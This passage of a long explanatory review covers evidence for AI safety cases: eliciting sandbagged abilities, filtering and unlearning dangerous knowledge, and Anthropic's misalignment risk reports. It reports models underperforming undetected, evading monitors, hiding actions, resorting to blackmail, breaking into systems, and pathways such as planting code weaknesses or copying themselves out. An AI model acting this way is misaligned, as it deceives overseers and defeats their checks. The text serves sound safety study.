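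Recovery was sometimes less complete, at 99%, 94% and 44% on three locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. On coding tasks, the method worked on models specialised in code but was fragile on a general reasoning model. It recovered nothing from models protected by circuit-breaking, a kind of training that makes a model scramble the relevant activations every time it runs.

The method also requires someone to know how to make the model answer honestly, for instance by entering the password. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were then enough to find the direction. A direction that Le and colleagues found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so the tester doesn't need examples of the dangerous ability. But directions didn't carry over between kinds of sandbagging. One that undid an instruction to underperform didn't undo sandbagging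 that came from fine-tuning.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) need a similar comparison in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They gave four models the same 400 questions twice, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They looked at the models' attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text. When a model was sandbagging, heads that normally worked in groups became less closely connected. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads did, in every combination of model and grouping method they tried. The amount recovered varied by model, and accuracy when answering honestly never fell by more than 1.25 percentage points.

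In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something and had a way to see it behave honestly. A tester with a new model has only a low score to go on. If an internal edit raises the score, the tester has found a hidden ability. If it doesn't, either the model lacks the ability or the edit was the wrong one, and the tester can't tell which. A method that unlocks a password-locked model also may not work on a model that hides things better. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that when a few rounds of prompting are enough to unlock a model organism, unlocking it is little evidence about more capable models.

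Further training, which had looked like the most dependable method, is not fully reliable either. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that some specially prepared test models could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the result shows what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. Still, it makes a low score from such a model weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an older one.

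### Tests that models no longer fail

Astra also shows how quickly a margin can disappear. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

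"Cannot rule out" means that the claim of inability has failed, although nobody has yet shown that the model has the ability. Showing that took OpenAI another 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training. Such contamination normally raises a score, so it does little to weaken a claim of inability, but it can invalidate evidence of ability. The testers therefore built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two undisclosed flaws. In sessions led by experts, it went from an opened web page to running commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold.

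OpenAI released the model two days later with a different safety argument, based on refusals, misuse classifiers, monitoring, limited access to the strongest cyber abilities, and better alignment. In one set of jailbreak tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That rate covers only the jailbreaks OpenAI chose to include, and it could be different for the ones people actually use. Any guarantee about a use distribution has this weakness, which the inability claim avoided while it was true.

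Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and development. By then the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, meaning that it scored too high for them to measure further improvement. Saturated tests no longer support the claim that a model isn't dangerous, but they don't show that it is dangerous either, because success on a proxy task doesn't prove the real ability.

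Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, whose main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this inadequate. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Five people at first gave other answers. After Anthropic contacted them, 15 of the 16 were in the lowest category, and the other had never answered the question directly.

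METR also doubted the threshold, because progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research. The harm may therefore not require the ability that Anthropic tried to rule out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a field of research. The evidence from public use is also a record of failures, but it comes from a far larger search than any developer could organise. Developers can't have this evidence before release, and they never get it for a model that stays inside the company.

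The problem had grown by August 2026, when Anthropic published its next risk report, which covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. A few measures still showed differences between models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, while two slightly earlier models scored 54.8% and 50.3%. Scores in that range are still useful for tracking progress, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do the work.

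### Where the claim is still strong

These doubts don't much weaken inability claims about less capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, considers the cyber template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, any doubt about the proxy tasks, the passing mark or sandbagging could change the conclusion. The institute expects developers of more capable models to add arguments about safeguards, which will usually still depend on some narrower inability. Some alignment arguments also rely on a model being unable to deceive its testers.

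Far below the threshold, the same doubts matter less, because several large errors would have to occur together for the model to reach it. The developer can therefore leave the model's exact ceiling unknown. Suppose the invented model had scored 2% after fine-tuning instead of before it. Its odds would have to rise 49-fold to reach 50%. An oversight as serious as leaving out fine-tuning, which changed the odds by a factor of 12 in the earlier example, would bring the score only to 20%. If retries were independent, an attacker would need 35 of them per task, where four were enough before. If the proxy tasks were also much easier than the real attack, a model could pass half of them and still be of little use to the attacker.

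## Can an ability be kept out of a model from the start, or removed for good?

A developer can also try to control what a model learns during training. If the training text contains nothing about growing a certain virus, we have good reason to expect the model to be bad at it, whichever prompts people try. The developer's record of how it made the model is then part of the evidence that the model lacks the ability, and that record doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions.

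In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. In unlearning, the developer trains the model on everything, then trains it further to remove the ability. Unlearning takes far less computation because the developer doesn't have to repeat the original training, but so far it has been much easier to undo than filtering.

### Leaving documents out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on filtered text so that they would learn little of the biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a public set of questions on subjects such as virology and gene delivery as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

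The filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklist terms, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

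The filtered models scored at about chance on the biology questions when given each possible answer on its own to rate. O'Brien and colleagues had to clean up the questions first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test. They found no decline in the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking is the activation-scrambling method that had defeated attempts to unlock sandbagging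 models.

The filtered models lacked the facts, but they still did well when the prompt included the abstract of a biology paper that contained the answer. Circuit-breaking made models fail even when the answer was in the prompt, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

How much this matters depends on whether the user or the model finds the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up a passage for the model could read it themselves. That is fair for their test, since they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It's less reassuring if the model could search fifty papers and combine them into a procedure its user could never have worked out.

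### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the model's weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the fact only if

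I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would have come out the same, apart from chance. A model that has never had any information about the answer meets this condition automatically. A model that has merely learned to keep quiet doesn't, and an attacker only has to stop it keeping quiet. To restore a missing fact, the attacker has to supply the fact.

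Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They applied unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts were independent, the retraining couldn't have taught the model the ones it was tested on, so any recovered accuracy had to come from knowledge that unlearning had left in place. Accuracy on those facts returned to at least 88% of its original level with every unlearning method they tried that left the model's other abilities largely intact.

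In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why good behaviour after unlearning is weak evidence that an ability is gone. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

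So three models could give nearly the same answers but differ in how easily a lost ability came back. Someone could have told them apart from a record of their training, but not by testing their outputs.

The third model also suggests a way to make unlearning last. Training a fresh model to imitate another is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues found that if they unlearned an ability first and then distilled the result, the new model was much slower to relearn it. In a less expensive version, they partly scrambled the unlearned model's weights by replacing θ with

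(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for a complete replacement. They then repaired the damaged model by having it imitate the unlearned one. At its strongest, this matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power. The main tests were on Korean and arithmetic in small models, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a large commercial one.

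Unlearning without this extra step is still not reliable. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing methods on public models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the methods removed an ability durably without damaging related ones. In five runs, Proud and Fram cut a model's success at writing Perl programs by more than half while leaving its Python and Bash nearly intact. All five models regained at least half of the loss after training on eight examples. Editing more of the model's layers tended to damage the other languages before eliminating its ability to write Perl.

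Some of their facts had also survived in a form that direct questions didn't reveal. Two edited models refused all 159 geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. Proud and Fram then had them judge a small model's candidate answers with a yes or no. When the right answer was on the list, the edited models picked it 90.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small model alone did slightly better across all 159 facts. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a newer method that slows recovery, but strong enough retraining still brings part of the ability back.

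### How much retraining undoes a filter?

Filtering lasts longer, but the evidence for that also comes from attacks, so it depends on which attacks researchers chose to test. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one fine-tuning run on 300 million tokens costs only about $50, and that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100.

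That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and expect the main obstacle to be getting data. The question sets and documents they used cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Data for other subjects, such as protein sequences, can be free. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models without any viral proteins, then restored the lost performance for under $80 using a type of sequence that is mostly in the public domain.

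The amount of training needed to undo filtering depends as much on how recovery is measured as on the attack. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training text for a model with a billion parameters. Undoing this took only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. But the two studies used different models, subjects, filters and measures of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict the text of medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text could. A model may get better at that partly by learning how such articles are written, which wouldn't help it answer a question about virology.

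Glarou and Jaggi made the filter's effect last longer by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The added steps did little harm to the model's other abilities. Undoing the combined effect took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on.

It isn't clear whether filters get stronger or weaker as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. The gap between filtered and unfiltered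 models widened with size, but larger models also needed proportionally less retraining to close it.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an explanation for both trends. As a model improves, it falls further behind an unfiltered model on the withheld skill, because the missing examples would have taught it more than the rest of the text can. But its general progress prepares it to learn the skill, so it needs fewer examples once it gets them. Their chess models learned a withheld skill with less than 1% of the data needed to learn it from scratch, or up to 7.5% counting a warm-up period without the missing examples. Models that had learned the skill and then unlearned it needed 5 to 20 times less data than models that had never learned it.

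Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining to undo filtering, even as a share of their original training. They suggest that the retraining required could become an obstacle for much larger models. Marosi and Antal's results suggest the opposite trend, with filters becoming easier to undo as models grow, so a developer can't safely extrapolate from small models.

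### What a training record can establish

One clear advantage of a training record over a test of behaviour is that a developer can sample the training text, which is finite and already on disk, but can't sample the uses people will invent next year. If experts read 3,000 documents chosen at random from a filtered collection and find nothing hazardous, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the collection's documents are hazardous. That figure stays the same however people use the model.

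If the unwanted text left after filtering makes up 0.1% of a collection of 300 million documents, that is still 300,000 documents. Even a small remainder can matter: Marosi and Antal found that chess models which had kept 3% of the relevant training signal needed only a quarter as much retraining as models that had kept none. The remainder may also be in unexpected places. Rathi and Radford recall that an early language model, GPT-2, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. Their filter looks for text *about* medicine, and they acknowledge that other text may teach a medical ability without mentioning the subject.

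*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that depends less on finding every relevant document. During training, the developer steers what the model learns from articles labelled as biology into a designated set of parameters, and later deletes those parameters. Biology articles that were missed in labelling mostly changed the same parameters, so the deletion also removed much of what the model had learned from those articles.

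A record can serve as evidence only if outsiders know what is in it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none specified exactly what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is similarly general. It describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future training. That description wouldn't support a claim that the model lacks any particular dangerous ability.

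Even a perfect record shows only which documents were absent. It remains possible for the model to work out what they contained.

### Missing facts and general skills

Whether a model can fill a gap in its training data depends on what the developer withheld. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues note, so removing that part can leave a gap the model can't fill. This seems to be true of much of what a model learns about a family of viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some viral families, the models got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that they couldn't fill the gap from what they had learned about the others.

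A skill can draw on almost everything in the training text. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check. At the first check of a new game, these models gave the top rank among legal replies to the move actually played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models trained on every kind of game. They still gave weight to illegal moves, but they had learned most of what makes a good reply from positions without a check. Marosi and Antal also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with documents about the programming language Rust cut to 3% of their usual share. Of the Rust functions it attempted, 18% still compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After more training with the documents restored, the figures were 37% and 41%.

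Algorithms fall in between, since a capable programmer can sometimes reinvent one. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress 20 well-known algorithms in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, then gave the models problems that required them. Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 20, mostly the simpler ones. With step-by-step hints, two of the models recovered all 20. Some of these successes may come from leftover memory, given how little unlearning removes. The source doesn't matter for a claim that a model lacks an ability, because the model could do the task either way. Larger models would probably recover more.

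Filtering therefore suits dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as how to make a particular pathogen more transmissible. It works much less well against cyberattacks. Finding a new flaw in a web browser, as GPT-6 Astra did, takes general skill in reading and writing code, and a model trained without any code would lose most of its commercial value. Planning is also hard to filter out, because a model can learn it from military history, recipes and project reports. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that unlearning has a related problem. A model may keep a general skill it learned from a set of documents after it has stopped repeating their contents, and a test of its answers may not reveal this.

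Filtering has also worked poorly for changing how models tend to behave. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without seeing the worst examples, because it requires no precise knowledge, and that a model may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

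## How do developers argue that a model's motivations are safe?

Developers can't reliably filter bad tendencies out of a model, so they try to train good ones into it and then have to show that the training worked. Anthropic has published the fullest arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rates it "very low, but not fully negligible". In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman said he knew of no earlier work from a leading developer that he would call a safety case for this kind of risk.

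Anthropic published several more reports of this kind in 2026. February's *Risk Report* (2026) based its argument about Claude Opus 4.6's motivations on four claims. The first two were that models trained by the company's usual methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursued consistently, and that tests of Opus 4.6 had found no such goals. The other two concerned ability rather than motivation, namely that the model couldn't undermine those tests and that it had only a limited ability to reason out of sight and carry out long tasks.

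By August the argument had grown to eight claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger system that the company kept for internal use. The report considers the danger that a model will use its access inside a powerful organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, plant weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to exploit, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

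The list doesn't include helping criminals or making honest mistakes, although the February version had included those made in high-stakes situations. The claim is therefore much narrower than "the model is safe". A model could satisfy it and still write phishing emails or accidentally delete a database.

### Adding up the risk

Anthropic calls misalignment known if the company has reason to think it exists, and unknown otherwise. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to bring it out. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for both to miss. For each kind, Anthropic considers the product

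p × h × u

where p is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic rates the factors in words and doesn't put numbers on them.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
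| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Not rated separately | Low | Low |

The misalignment Anthropic knows about is mostly a willingness to break rules to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the model Claude Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned release so far. It also reports that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, and that earlier versions in rare cases tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic rates the expected harm as low because the model doesn't seem to have goals beyond doing its task well.

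The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a model can do great damage incidentally while pursuing some other goal. Anthropic's threat model covers part of this, because in April it included the side effects of misaligned actions as well as intended harm, but it doesn't cover carelessness. If a model carelessly sets up a team of other AI agents and they misbehave, their behaviour may count as misalignment, but the model's mistake in setting them up doesn't.

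The sum also depends on the list of pathways. Anthropic claims the list is sufficient, mainly because it thought carefully and found no other important ones. Mowshowitz would find success against the eight pathways more reassuring if they were a "held out test set", meaning dangers the company hadn't thought about when it designed its defences. Anthropic did have these eight in mind, so its defences may work less well against a ninth. Inability arguments that rely on red teams have the same problem.

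### Why Anthropic expects to have noticed

Anthropic uses four kinds of evidence to argue that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist. It doesn't claim that such misalignment would do little harm.

Developers argue partly from experience with earlier models. Anthropic believes that models up to Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden consistent bad goals through heavy use, including in high-stakes work. It saw none of the warning signs it would have expected if they had such goals, so it infers that its training tends not to produce them and that a new model trained in much the same way probably lacks them too.

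This inference is weaker the more a new model differs from its predecessors. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Anthropic also says the inference would fail completely for a model so unwilling to risk discovery that it did nothing noticeable for many months after release. It thinks this is very unlikely in models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect to have seen less successful attempts first.

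Anthropic also examines which behaviors training rewards. For Mythos Preview, it searched for training tasks that might encourage the model to pursue goals far beyond the task, or to gather power and resources to score well. No task rated highly for either. Anthropic also checked separately for tasks the model could cheat on, and it found and fixed many problems but missed some.

Checks like these can catch only some sources of misalignment. Anthropic expects to find signs in the training tasks or data if training directly rewards a bad behaviour, or rewards a mild one that leads to worse behaviour in other settings. But a model may retain bad behaviour from its original training text, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail when working as agents. It may also generalise badly from examples that each look harmless, or it may already be misaligned and deliberately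 produce innocent-looking work. Anthropic worries less about retained behaviour and bad generalisation, because it sees no reason to expect the resulting misalignment to be strategic or consistent across contexts.

A third kind of evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned. Anthropic has trained such models, but found that small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the findings apply to the newer model.

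The remaining evidence is the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic tests and audits a model's behaviour. The obvious worry is evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognises that someone is testing it. Anthropic thinks this only partly undermines the results, but Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, because such a model has the most reason to behave well when it suspects a test. He also worries that developers who know what a test will measure tend to end up training for it. Claude raised the same concern when Anthropic had it review the risk report.

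None of these arguments is very strong by itself. Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" based on earlier models, and again based on the alignment assessment. It concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" based on the model organisms and the training process. It then combines these arguments to conclude that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

That step is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of missing a misaligned model. The chance that all four miss it is about 0.8% (0.3⁴) if they are independent, but near 30% if one flaw would defeat them all. In April Anthropic described its sources of evidence as "often independent", but most of them would fail together if the model were good at hiding things.

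### The inability claim underneath

Anthropic's first claim in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate models and prevent harm. It found that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of what they write, disguising their actions, and acting selectively. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

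An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that before the assessment there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that the assessment would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose the assessment would catch a misaligned model only 20% of the time, because such a model is good at hiding its misalignment. After the same clean result, the chance that the model is misaligned is still about 4%.

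Covert capabilities would also weaken the monitoring meant to limit the harm. If 80% of the harm gets past monitoring instead of 10%, p and u each grow about eightfold, and their product grows about 60-fold. Even a 5% chance that the model can hide this well would roughly quadruple the overall estimate.

This alignment claim therefore has the same weaknesses as the inability claim it depends on. A model good at hiding things might also hide that ability. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic could easily be wrong about these capabilities because they would be covert. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true over time.

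OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could already underperform undetected when the company pushed it to. That is probably much easier than hiding a goal through months of ordinary work, but it is one of the abilities a model must lack for Anthropic's argument to hold. Anthropic lists two related limitations of its case: its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

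### Does alignment travel with the model?

In August, Anthropic defined misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, and if it influences the output or plausibly could. Scheming can therefore count as misalignment even if the output looks harmless. Mowshowitz quotes the definition in full and likes it, with some reservations.

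Under this definition, the same model can be aligned in one conversation and misaligned in the next. Let P(x) be how often context x comes up in use, m(x) the chance that the model's computation there is misaligned, and d(x) the harm that would follow after safeguards have done their work. The total expected harm is then

Σ P(x) m(x) d(x)

This has the same form as the failure rate in a use-distribution guarantee, so new uses can change the total even if the model stays the same.

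Anthropic's assessments have depended on how people use its models. In April it left out harm through external use because only a small group of customers had access to Mythos Preview. When it later made its Fable 5 model generally available, Anthropic noted that this created new pathways to harm. In August it argued that catastrophic harm was less likely to come from external use than from internal use, but it rated such harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Most unforeseen uses will also be external.

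An alignment claim could still cover unforeseen uses, because changes in P(x) hardly matter if m(x) is close to zero in every context. But a developer can't observe every context, so it needs a reason to expect that good behaviour in the tested ones will continue in the rest. One possible reason is that a stable set of values produces the behaviour in all of them.

Anthropic's argument about pervasive misalignment is that if bad motivations were active in most contexts, tests would probably have found them somewhere, provided the model couldn't hide them. The tests are therefore evidence that m(x) isn't high nearly everywhere. They are much weaker evidence that it is low everywhere, because they could miss context-dependent misalignment.

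Anthropic is less confident in its claim about context-dependent misalignment, and the arguments for it are mostly weaker versions of the ones above. It adds another argument from inability, which is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight pathways, and current models aren't capable enough.

In April, Anthropic was mainly concerned about contexts that both trigger a bad behaviour and offer a good opportunity to do harm, which it expected to be "rare, but possible". That expectation makes sense if the trigger is unrelated to the opportunity, as with an odd habit left over from the training text.

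Mowshowitz points out that a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that it isn't in training or an evaluation, or when it believes it has a lot to gain. Such a model would behave well in any test it recognised and misbehave when it had a good opportunity, so context-dependent misalignment could be at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind. Anthropic acknowledges that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

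The share of harm left unmitigated depends on both the model and its surroundings. For most pathways inside the company, Anthropic argues that a model would need several attempts to do catastrophic harm, and that many of these would happen where the company monitors. It also argues that monitoring would catch at least one attempt and that staff would then intervene. This is a control argument, like the example of the robber in jail. Another organisation running the same model without similar monitoring couldn't rely on this part of the case.

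Even at Anthropic, problems can go unnoticed. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, one of the company's 2026 cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude broke into real systems during tests, went undetected for about three months.

Safety engineers who follow Nancy Leveson would reject any safety argument based only on a model's motivations. Anthropic's formula partly meets this objection by including safeguards. But the more the conclusion depends on those safeguards, the less it applies to the model in settings that lack them.

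Motivations could also change after release, and an assessment before release can't establish the motivations of a model that keeps changing afterwards. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers how misalignment might spread while a model is in use. Redwood expects this risk to grow as models become more capable and as companies let them keep memories, see more of the company's work and continue learning. It found that Anthropic's report on Mythos was the only company report to discuss the problem explicitly for a particular deployment.

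### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low but not negligible" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, then raised it to "low" in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for the Claude 5.1 models explains that the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low".

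Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so the incidents didn't necessarily reveal a new kind of misalignment. They mainly cast doubt on how well the company had judged the consequences of misalignment it already knew about.

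Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic's arguments ever supported "very low". In one of its eight claims, the company rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so by Anthropic's own ratings it should be at least "low". Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", but notes that the labels have no strict definitions. Anthropic hasn't used them consistently either. Before the August change, the Mythos 5 system card described the risk as remaining "low".

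External reviewers have checked parts of the case. METR (2026) had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, and reviewed both the original and a revised version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a written report can check its reasoning much better than the evidence behind it.

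People also dispute how much the assessment adds to what they would have believed anyway. In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research argued in August that current assessments are weak evidence for such conclusions. But it also thought the assessments weren't yet critical, because models at about this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone assessed them.

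In the invented example, this means trusting the 5% starting estimate more than the 90% detection rate. That may be reasonable for Mythos Preview, but a more capable model could do more harm and might be better at hiding its motivations, so developers would need stronger assessments. Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think these errors posed a significant safety risk at that level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

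## Why does good behaviour in tests not settle what a model will do elsewhere?

Someone could accept every test result Anthropic has published and still doubt that its models will behave well in new situations. A safe model and a model that is safe only in situations like the tests would both pass any finite set of tests, so running more tests of the same kind can't settle which one the developer has.

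The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say the end of this year, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald people have examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but the first implies that an emerald dug up next January will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

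Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, adapt this to AI with the word "saferous". For any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the model, saferous behaviour is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trains a model on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones, because the training examples are the same. They point out that most jailbreaks can be seen as introducing a change of this kind, after which a model that refused throughout its training stops refusing.

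They also show how little the tests establish by pure logic. In a simple version of their argument, there are n situations, the model is either safe or dangerous in each, and testers have found it safe in m of them. The number of complete patterns of behaviour that fit the results is

2ⁿ⁻ᵐ

and in any given untested situation, exactly half of those patterns are dangerous. If every pattern were equally likely, a million clean tests would leave the chance of danger in the next new situation at 50%, where it started. Experience with earlier models wouldn't help, because that is also a finite record, and the same count applies to the ways it could continue.

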